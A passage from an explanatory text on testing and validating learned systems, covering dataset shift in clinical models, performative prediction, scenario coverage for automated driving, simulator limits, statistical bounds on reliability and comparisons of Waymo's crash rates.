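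These "laws" are generalisations from a modest number of large systems. They are also hard to refute, because if a program stays useful for decades without changes, a defender can say it wasn't really E-type. Lehman's mechanism is more useful than the claim that it always operates, because an engineer can check whether a particular system changes the work around it.

A learned component makes a system harder to adapt. If a hospital changes its rounds, a programmer can edit a written rule about when to send alerts. A model fitted to records of the old rounds has no such rule to edit, and the records of new rounds needed to refit it accumulate only while the hospital works with the outdated model.

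### A sepsis alert at one hospital

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, included in its product a model for predicting sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model is a widely discussed example of hospital software that performed worse than expected on data other than its developer's. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

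Wong and colleagues measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76–83%, but they found 63%. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

This result dates from 2021, and Epic has since revised the model. It is also not clean evidence of change over time, because Epic had developed the model on older data from other hospitals, and Wong and colleagues used their own definition of sepsis. The gap could come from the different hospitals, the years in between or the definition.

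Later events at the same hospital are better evidence of change over time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020 because the first wave of COVID-19 was setting off so many spurious ones. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had one for another reason. Both the mix of patients and what their symptoms indicated had changed within weeks.

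More recent work suggests that such changes are not confined to one product or supplier. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, studied the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, they found harmful data shifts between types of hospital and during the pandemic. Retraining the model when the data had shifted helped during the pandemic.

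### When a correct warning looks false

If staff act on a model's predictions, the new records may not show what it should have predicted, although retraining assumes that they do. Suppose an early-warning tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without help. Nurses and doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The record then shows 100 alerts and ten deteriorations, so the tool appears to have been right about 10% of the patients it flagged, when it was right about 40%.

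If the hospital retrains the tool on this record, the new version will learn that patients like these have a 10% risk. It may then stop flagging them, and about 40 in every 100 will deteriorate. The next retraining will learn that higher risk and restore the alerts. The tool could alternate between flagging these patients and missing them, and its measured accuracy would be lowest just after the periods when it helped patients most.

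Using a model can also make its predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect. For example, if a model predicts that a certain group will do badly, doctors may withhold a demanding treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, which appears to confirm the prediction, so the model's use has harmed them without reducing its accuracy.

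Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after release is useless for deciding on treatment. If the tool gave a group of patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and 40% deteriorated both before and after the ward began using it, acting on the alerts didn't change how many deteriorated. To find out whether its tool helps, a hospital therefore needs to compare its patients with similar patients whose doctors didn't see the alerts.

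### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining then finds the best model for the data that the previous model helped to produce.

A model is performatively stable if retraining would return the same model. In symbols, θ* is stable if

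θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

so that no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that θ* brings about.

One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to people it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The numbers here are invented and deliberately large, but follow the formula of their simplest case. Half the borrowers would default 70% of the time if everyone paid the same rate, and the other half 30% of the time. Every ten points of predicted risk above 50% adds two points to the real risk, and every ten points below takes two away. For the riskier half, retraining goes like this:

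| Version of the model | Predicted default rate | Default rate once the bank acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% |
| Second | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

At the stable point the prediction is exactly right, and any test on the bank's own records will confirm it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that a stable model appears optimal on the data it gives rise to. But five in every hundred of the riskier borrowers default because of the interest rate. The safer half gains by the same amount, so whether the outcome is acceptable depends on a judgement about fairness, which the error rate doesn't measure.

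A different model has the lowest error after the bank acts on its predictions. It predicts 83.3% for the riskier group, of whom 76.7% then default. Its predictions are too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because using it widens the gap between the two groups' default rates, which makes defaults easier to predict. Choosing a model to minimise this error would improve the bank's statistics but harm the riskier borrowers.

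Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss.

A team that sees its model stop changing under retraining can't conclude that it has found a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and another in which retraining converges on the model with the highest loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that retraining may end at different stable points depending on where it started.

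The theory also assumes that nothing else changes. It requires the same model to produce the same data whenever it is used, so it cannot account for a recession. It treats the loss as fixed too, whereas GPT-4o changed what its users valued. A bank sees one set of defaults that reflects its interest rates, the economy and its customers' habits together. Monitoring can reveal that something has changed, but finding out how much of the change the bank caused requires a comparison or an experiment.

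### Systems that hold steady for years

Some patterns of use stay stable after release. Practical guidance stayed at about 29% of ChatGPT messages throughout the year that Chatterji and colleagues studied, while writing fell by a third. Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample. If the kinds of request stay the same and only their shares change, developers can reweight old test results instead of starting again, but they still have to check that the old grades are valid.

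Some learned components have also kept working for years in ordinary use. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined Google's eye-screening model at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Experts graded the photographs of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients screened. The model detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. Because these figures pool the whole period, they could miss a modest decline, but they rule out a collapse like the one in Michigan.

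Eye-screening models are easier to test after release than models that predict sepsis. The signs of the disease in a retina have not changed, and specialists can grade the same photograph years later. Treating the patient afterwards doesn't alter what the photograph showed, so acting on the model's output doesn't distort the test. New cameras remain a risk, as D'Amour and colleagues showed by training ten versions of the retinal model.

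Whether a model's performance is stable also depends on what is measured. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, using data from one year's admissions to American veterans' hospitals, then tested them on the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. The overestimates wouldn't matter to a ward that always checks its ten highest-risk patients, but a ward that responds whenever the predicted risk passes 20% would send nurses to more and more people who didn't need them.

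## How can tests be chosen when the mix of conditions is unknown?

Davis and colleagues could test their kidney models on nine later years of admissions because hospitals already had the records. Developers of a new system have no records of its future use, so they must choose the test cases themselves. A test set has coverage if it includes every kind of condition that may occur in use, and it is representative if those kinds appear in the same proportions as they do in use.

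Coverage helps testers find out whether any kind of condition makes the system fail, while representativeness helps them estimate how often it will fail. Suppose a driverless taxi meets a horse once in 100,000 drives. A representative sample of 10,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no horse, so testers would probably learn nothing about how the car responds to one. A covering set of 200 tests would include a horse. If the car fails only that test, the developers have found a fault, but the 0.5% failure rate in the tests is 500 times the rate at which horses will cause failures on the road.

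Teams also use "coverage" in more than one sense. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) separates coverage of the operational design domain from coverage of the driving data. If a team recorded only in summer, its tests could cover everything in the recordings and still include no snow.

### Too many combinations

Suppose engineers describe a street scene by 20 attributes, such as weather, type of road and speed of traffic, with five possible values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about three million years.

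Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. Testers choose cases so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. The 20 attributes form 190 pairs with 25 combinations of values each, or 4,750 combinations in total. Each test covers 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

Pairwise tests can expose a fault that two conditions cause together. Dreossi and colleagues found a detector that missed traffic cones in front of an orange car. Pairwise tests would have included that combination if somebody had listed the car's colour as an attribute.

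Pairwise tests may miss faults that appear only when three or more conditions combine. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a finding by the US standards agency NIST that no failure needed more than four to six conditions. It also reports the view that testing pairs alone is not enough for mission-critical software. The 20 attributes have 142,500 three-way combinations and about three million four-way combinations.

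Testing a combination of conditions once may also not be enough for a learned component. A written rule that mishandles cyclists on rainy nights will usually do so every time, but a learned detector might find 97 of every 100 such cyclists. A single test would then have a 97% chance of missing the weakness.

Testers also cannot treat the pass rate on pairwise tests as the system's accuracy. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that the method works with sets of combinations, not probabilities, so the tests include fog about as often as clear weather.

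### Two testers and one classifier

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of test cases can matter. A supplier promises that its classifier will tell dogs from cats correctly in 90% of pictures taken in Germany. The classifier is in fact right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two experienced testers each choose 1,000 pictures:

| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
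|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| True mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although neither has misjudged a single picture.

If they learn that Germany has about three dogs to every four cats, they can reweight their results, and both will get 90.7%. But because the first tester used only 100 pictures of dogs, that tester's reweighted accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with about two for a representative sample of the same size.

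If nobody knows the ratio of dogs to cats, the testers can conclude only that the accuracy lies between 85% (all dogs) and 95% (all cats). Testing more pictures would make the figures for dogs and cats more precise, but the range would stay ten points wide. The classifier reaches the promised 90% accuracy only if dogs make up no more than half the pictures.

Even this range holds only if every picture shows a dog or a cat. A classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat" is wrong about every rabbit. If a tenth of the pictures show rabbits and the rest follow the German ratio, its accuracy is 81.6%, below the supposed minimum.

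The customer could avoid the ratio by requiring 90% for dogs and for cats separately. The classifier would then fail on dogs, whatever the mix. Wiesbrock recommends separate requirements for fairness. Suppose a train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track, and its detector misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, and the system appears to pass. Separate requirements expose the difference, but testers then need enough cases from every group, and somebody still has to list the groups.

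### Wiesbrock's method

Wiesbrock's proposal is to write the mix down before testing begins. The main example is obstacle detection for driverless trains:

1. Engineers write an ontology, a structured list of the things a train may meet and their attributes. They divide each attribute into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Choosing one class for each attribute produces an abstract test case.
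2. They give each class a marginal probability, which is how often it occurs regardless of everything else.
3. They describe the dependencies between attributes. For example, it does not snow in warm weather, and high-speed lines have few sharp bends.
4. An algorithm calculates how likely each combination is, and a computer draws test cases at random with those probabilities. It then fills in exact values. If "fast" means 50–150 km/h, one case might get 87 km/h.
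5. A formula gives the number of tests, so the team knows when to stop.

The third step prevents impossible tests. Suppose it is cold 40% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the computer chose temperature and snow independently, 3% of its test cases would have snow in warm weather and 2% would have snow in the cold. The rule against warm snow puts all the snow in cold cases, while keeping 40% of cases cold and 5% snowy.

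For looser relationships, such as the one between temperature and time of day, engineers give a curve and state how closely the weather follows it. The algorithm then looks for probabilities that fit the curve as well as possible without changing the marginal probabilities. This saves the engineers from filling in a table of conditional probabilities, which they would have to redo whenever they split a class.

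The simplest stopping rule is

n ≥ (z / d)² · p

where n is the number of tests, p is the failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a team needs about 9,600 tests. For a rate of one in a million and a margin of half that, it needs about 15 million. The system passes if its measured failure rate is below the permitted rate by more than d.

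The marginal probabilities come from weather services, railway institutes and other published statistics. Some follow from symmetry, since a line that bends left in one direction bends right in the other. Where there are no data, Wiesbrock uses general statistical results or gives every class the same probability. Car makers also have records from cars already on the road, which *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) uses to estimate how often driving situations occur. Dependencies between conditions matter there too. For example, a low sun can blind a camera, and in winter it may coincide with the evening rush hour.

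The formula allows for chance in drawing the tests, but not for mistakes in the probabilities. If somebody enters the ratio of dogs to cats the wrong way round, the classifier's accuracy comes out at 89.3%, and it wrongly fails to meet the promised 90%. Testing a million more pictures would not correct the error. The railway example also contains simplifications that could matter. For instance, its cars do not slow down as they approach a level crossing, where a train might hit them.

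Wiesbrock argues that any approximation to the real mix of conditions is better than none, and reports earlier experiments in which rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection. The method has yet to be tested in depth on a real AI system. The argument is convincing for estimates of average performance, but a representative sample of 9,600 cases will almost certainly omit a condition that occurs once in a million. A team using the method would still need covering tests for rare dangers.

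### Estimating what nobody has seen

An ontology can't include conditions that nobody thought of, but a team can estimate how often they will occur. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which dates from attempts to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 drives and sorts each one into a situation type, and 120 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next drive will have a new type is 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%. When each drive is compared with the other 9,999, 1.2% of them have a type that appears in none of the others, so the next drive should have a new type about as often.

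The estimate does not require knowing how many types exist or how common each is. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing, borrowing from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to find.

The estimate would also distinguish the two imaginary cities with equally frequent unusual events. It would be close to zero in the city with few kinds of event, where practically none appears just once, and close to 100% in the other, where nearly every recorded event is the only one of its kind. A fleet operator could therefore use its own logs to check Koopman's claim that streets have a heavy tail.

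The result depends on several assumptions:

- The drives are independent of one another and come from the same mix as future drives. A fleet that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city breaks this assumption.
- Testers do not go looking for odd conditions. Böhme tried the estimate with a tool that deliberately favours inputs similar to ones that led somewhere new. On six programs, with 8.2 months of running time in total, the bias was still fairly low and shrank as the tests continued.
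- Somebody recognises a new type when it appears. If the software logs a car hanging from a crane as an ordinary car, the count of new types does not rise.
- Everyone sorts the drives into the same types. If "rain" becomes "drizzle", "shower" and "cloudburst", more types will appear only once.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types that have some examples but too few to rely on. It also shows how much the choice of types matters. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement turned 14 activities into 78 types. With a still finer division, about 95% of the expected use fell into types with fewer than five examples.

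Pal and colleagues found the same 95% when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by main diagnosis, and they take the match as a sign that the method is general. But there are so many diagnosis codes that few could appear five times among 275 patients, so the figure may mainly reflect the small sample.

The estimate also gives only the total probability of all unseen types. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the usual results do not apply to the probability of any single unseen event. Those results also don't measure how dangerous the new types are. If one new situation in 1,000 led to a crash, the 1.2% would mean about 1.2 crashes per 100,000 drives, but nobody can measure that share for unseen situations.

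### Testing by scenario

Many developers of automated vehicles test scenarios instead of sampling whole drives. They start with a situation, such as another car cutting in, and vary the speeds and distances. This avoids much of the repetition in whole drives. In the 1,104 hours of driving simulated for *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), four combinations of features accounted for 95% of the observations, and some others never occurred.

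A list of scenarios can also leave out categories. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes how to calculate how much data a team needs to be fairly sure of including a missing category. The team assumes that one more category exists and assigns it a probability. If that probability is one in 10,000, about 30,000 recorded scenarios give a 95% chance of including the category. The result depends on the probability the team chooses, and a rarer category would need more data.

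Within one scenario, testers save effort by trying the hardest version and assuming that the system can handle easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using eight openly available autopilots in simulation. The autopilots had to merge, change lanes and cross junctions, and the tests were easier when the other vehicles were further away.

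Five of the eight autopilots passed a hard test and then had a safety failure in an easier one. The five were all four autopilots that use a single large learned model and only one of the four with separate modules. The single-model autopilots failed this way in 1.7–7.3% of tests in the scenarios affected. Another autopilot merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the researchers added a second car ten metres further back, which should have made no difference.

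Even braking was inconsistent in seven of the eight autopilots. One called Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop if it began braking at 27.5 metres a second than if it had already slowed to that speed from 30. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore did not show that the car could stop from every lower speed. This fault also affected autopilots with separate modules, so learning is not the only cause. These are research systems and open-source software. Commercial driverless cars may behave more consistently, but their developers would have to check this before relying on the shortcut.

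### Very small domains

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to divide the operational design domain into small parts, called micro-ODDs, and validate them one at a time. Schäfer and Cichon (2025) tried this in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* with a simulated locomotive in a Munich freight yard. The locomotive's only task was to move from one track to another in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

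The tests used cubes as obstacles, with edges from half a metre to three metres, which avoided having to list animals, people and fallen branches. There were 56 tests, covering eight situations with six sizes of cube and with no cube. The locomotive handled most of the smaller cubes, but it began to miss cubes with edges of about two metres and failed to detect the largest ones. Its obstacle detector has no learned component and groups laser points by a fixed rule, yet it failed on the larger cubes, which look easier to detect. Testing with only the smallest cube would not have revealed this fault.

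The tests also showed that the locomotive's map was too coarse. It described 1.5 kilometres of track with 27 points, so on bends the software mistook obstacles beside the track for obstacles on it.

The 56 runs gave useful results, but only for one movement in fine weather. Testing with and without rain, in daylight and at dusk, and with two types of movement would already multiply the number of domains by eight. Cubes also test only whether the system detects an object, so a car that must treat a child differently from a plastic bag needs other tests.

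### How far can testers trust a simulator?

Simulation makes most of these methods practical. Testers can draw scenes at random from a stated mix, which gives a failure rate for that mix, or use the results of earlier runs to steer the search towards failures. The toolkit built by Dreossi and colleagues does both. A steered search finds faults faster, but if 40 of its 100 runs end in a crash, that 40% does not estimate how often crashes will happen on the road.

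A simulated test can also start from a real event. Dreossi and colleagues recreated a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid an automated car and a left-turning car from each other until just before they collided. The researchers varied the cars' starting positions so that they could work out how much warning the automated car would have needed to avoid the crash reliably.

A simulator's results depend on how accurately it reproduces images, physics and the behaviour of other road users. Small errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a car really fails in one scene in 1,000 and the simulator gets the outcome wrong in one scene in 100. In 100,000 scenes, it will report about 1,100 failures, of which about 1,000 are false. Engineers can inspect the reported failures to find the real faults, but they can't use the total as a failure rate.

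In Gao and colleagues' study of junction turns, up to 12% of the recorded human drives failed in the simulators, which gives some idea of the size of such errors. Unless the drivers made real mistakes, these failures came from errors in the simulator or the pass rule. Schäfer and Cichon did not compare their results with runs by a real locomotive.

Developers can check a simulator by recreating scenes from the road or a test track in it and comparing the outcomes. This works best for ordinary scenes, because they have many recordings of them. Simulation is most attractive for rare events, but developers have few or no recordings of those, so they must assume that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary traffic is also accurate for events such as a lorry shedding its load.

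### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis thinks simulated mileage proves very little. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he argues that testers of conventional software can measure which statements and branches of a program their tests have run. Driverless cars have no comparable measure. Testers can count how many artificial neurons their tests activate, but nobody knows how that count relates to the situations that matter on the road. Without a measure of coverage, he argues, nobody can tell when a car has passed enough tests.

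In an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), Sifakis rejected safety claims based on 10 or 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He wants companies to relate simulated miles to real ones and to state the weather, roads and vehicles involved. He estimates that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres, which testers can check one by one and then in combination. The combinations are harder to check, since 15 manoeuvres make 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three. Sifakis has an interest in the debate because he advises Cao Cao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis and has adopted this step-by-step approach.

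Developers reply that some events are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo can create that event in a closed-loop simulator, where the other traffic reacts to its car, and look for failures before the car encounters such an event on the road.

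This is a good argument for using simulation to find faults, which doesn't require a coverage criterion. A realistic crash in a simulator reveals a fault even if many other situations remain untested. Sifakis's objection applies to inferring that a car is safe because it has driven billions of simulated miles without a crash. Waymo doesn't rely on that inference alone. It also cites its safety record on real roads.

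Waymo's recalls support part of the objection. The company has simulated tens of billions of miles, but its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software update meant to prevent this. The mileage figure does not show which kinds of closed lane Waymo had simulated; that would take a list of them with the result for each.

Sifakis goes too far, however, when he tells Yicai that without a coverage standard there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Running every branch of even a conventional program doesn't prove that it has no defects, as he acknowledges in his paper. A fleet's accident record is evidence even if nobody can list the situations behind it. His proposal is close to Wiesbrock's. He wants testers to choose scenarios from statistics about real traffic and add rare but severe hazards that the statistics would under-represent.

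## How much operating experience is enough?

How much a fleet's accident record proves depends on how rare the failures are and on whether future driving resembles past driving.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of p per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The car completes one mile without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A tester who has seen n clean miles can ask how high p could be before such a record had only a 5% chance of occurring:

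e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit is therefore about three failures per million miles. The car may fail much less often. But a car that fails once per million miles would have a 37% chance of no failures over that distance, so we can't rule out that rate.

The formula works for any system whose failures people can count. If a hospital uses a dosing calculator for 3,000 patients without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is one per 1,000 patients. This assumes that somebody notices every error, which is reasonable for car crashes but less so for patients whom an early-warning tool misses.

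In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to driverless cars for RAND, a policy research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the mileage needed to support various claims about a driverless fleet, and how long 100 cars would take to cover it if they drove day and night at 25 mph. The first and third rows extend the same calculation:

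| Claim about the fleet's death rate | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, with 50% confidence and no deaths | 64 million | 3 years |
| The same, with 95% confidence | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, with 95% confidence and one death on the way | 435 million | 20 years |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The last figure is so large because measuring a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

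Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove that self-driving cars were safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but mostly while carrying passengers, so the public was using the cars while the evidence accumulated.

### Earlier limits

Engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

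Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether testers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

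Road deaths are much more common than that. At 25 mph, a car that matched the death rate of human driving would have one death about every 3.7 million hours, so a large fleet can gather relevant evidence within years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers at City University in London, reached a similar limit in 1993 by asking how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep running. Suppose an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has only an even chance of completing another 1,000. For a 95% chance, it would need 19,000 failure-free hours first. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be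 scientifically justified "relatively modest".

### Adding what engineers already know

Strigini still considers Kalra and Paddock's conclusion correct if mileage is the only evidence, according to a message Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list. Developers usually have other evidence, such as track tests, design reviews and the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the mileage, but it normally requires assigning a probability to every possible failure rate before the car has driven, and nobody can justify so many numbers.

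Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini and others, lets an assessor state only one or two prior beliefs that they can defend, then use the worst case consistent with them. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident beforehand that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate. The 10% is placed just above the human rate because, among cars worse than human drivers, one that is only slightly worse is the most likely to have a clean record.

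Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε a tenth of the human rate and p the human rate. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

With the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives these results:

| Initial confidence | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
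| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Good evidence beforehand can therefore reduce the driving required by about 200 million miles. An assessor who starts at 50% gets no reduction, which fits Ladkin's (2025) prediction in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Bayesian calculations would give similar answers to Kalra and Paddock's.

The reduction in required road miles is valid only if the initial confidence is justified. An assessor who claims 90% when the evidence supports 70% will stop 138 million miles too early. The initial evidence must also be separate from the road miles, or the assessor will count the same miles twice. For a learned component, 90% is hard to justify, since neither a good test score nor billions of simulated miles is enough on its own.

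### More work zones, more failures

All these calculations assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Suppose a car has one failure per million miles on ordinary roads and 100 per million in work zones. The city then starts a large programme of road repairs:

| Share of miles in work zones | Failures on ordinary roads, per million total miles | Failures in work zones, per million total miles | Overall rate |
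|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The overall rate nearly triples, although the car is exactly the same. A limit calculated from the old record would no longer apply.

An operator that logs work zones separately could try to predict the new failure rate by reweighting its data to match the new mix of miles. But ten million miles with the old mix include only 10,000 miles in work zones, with one expected failure. If one failure is observed, the 95% range for the work-zone rate runs from about 2.5 to 557 failures per million miles. The predicted overall rate could then be anywhere from 1 to 12 failures per million miles, even though ten million miles are plenty for estimating the average rate under the old mix.

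Waymo's mix of streets changed in a similar way when the company expanded in San Francisco, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The areas it first drove in had a human crash rate below the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above that average. Comparing Waymo's own crash rates before and after the launch would therefore have made its cars look worse than they were.

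### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
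| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, and average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police.

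The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. The advantage would disappear only if 3.77 were more than five times the true human rate.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If Waymo had missed six serious crashes, the true count would be three times as high, though still about 84% below the figure for human drivers.

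The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such incidents for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

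IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the difference at 68% for all such crashes and 81% for those with injuries. The agreement on injuries is reassuring, although IIHS also relied on Waymo's published mileage. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Results for individual cities varied more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had few miles of data. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, over 21 million miles. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but a city's first results can still be far from its later ones.

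### Too few miles to compare deaths

The American traffic death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. At that rate, about 250 million miles without a death would now satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test. Waymo has driven further than that, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

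In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share was a third of a death in a three-vehicle crash and a seventh in a seven-car crash, for a total of 0.47. Koopman compares this with 0.63–0.7 for human drivers over 100 million miles and calls the two roughly comparable.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles is 63%, but the expected number is one. Compared with that expected number, Waymo's total of 0.47 by Koopman's method of counting is about half the human figure. But one more death in a three-vehicle crash would raise Waymo's total to 0.80, so Koopman is right that there is far too little data for confidence.

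A dispute in New York shows how much can depend on one crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) examines a report that found Waymo's cars more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers. One crash in San Francisco in January 2025 made up a third of the report's statistical case. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one of them and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. Most people would not blame the Waymo, but a count of all fatal crashes has to include this one.

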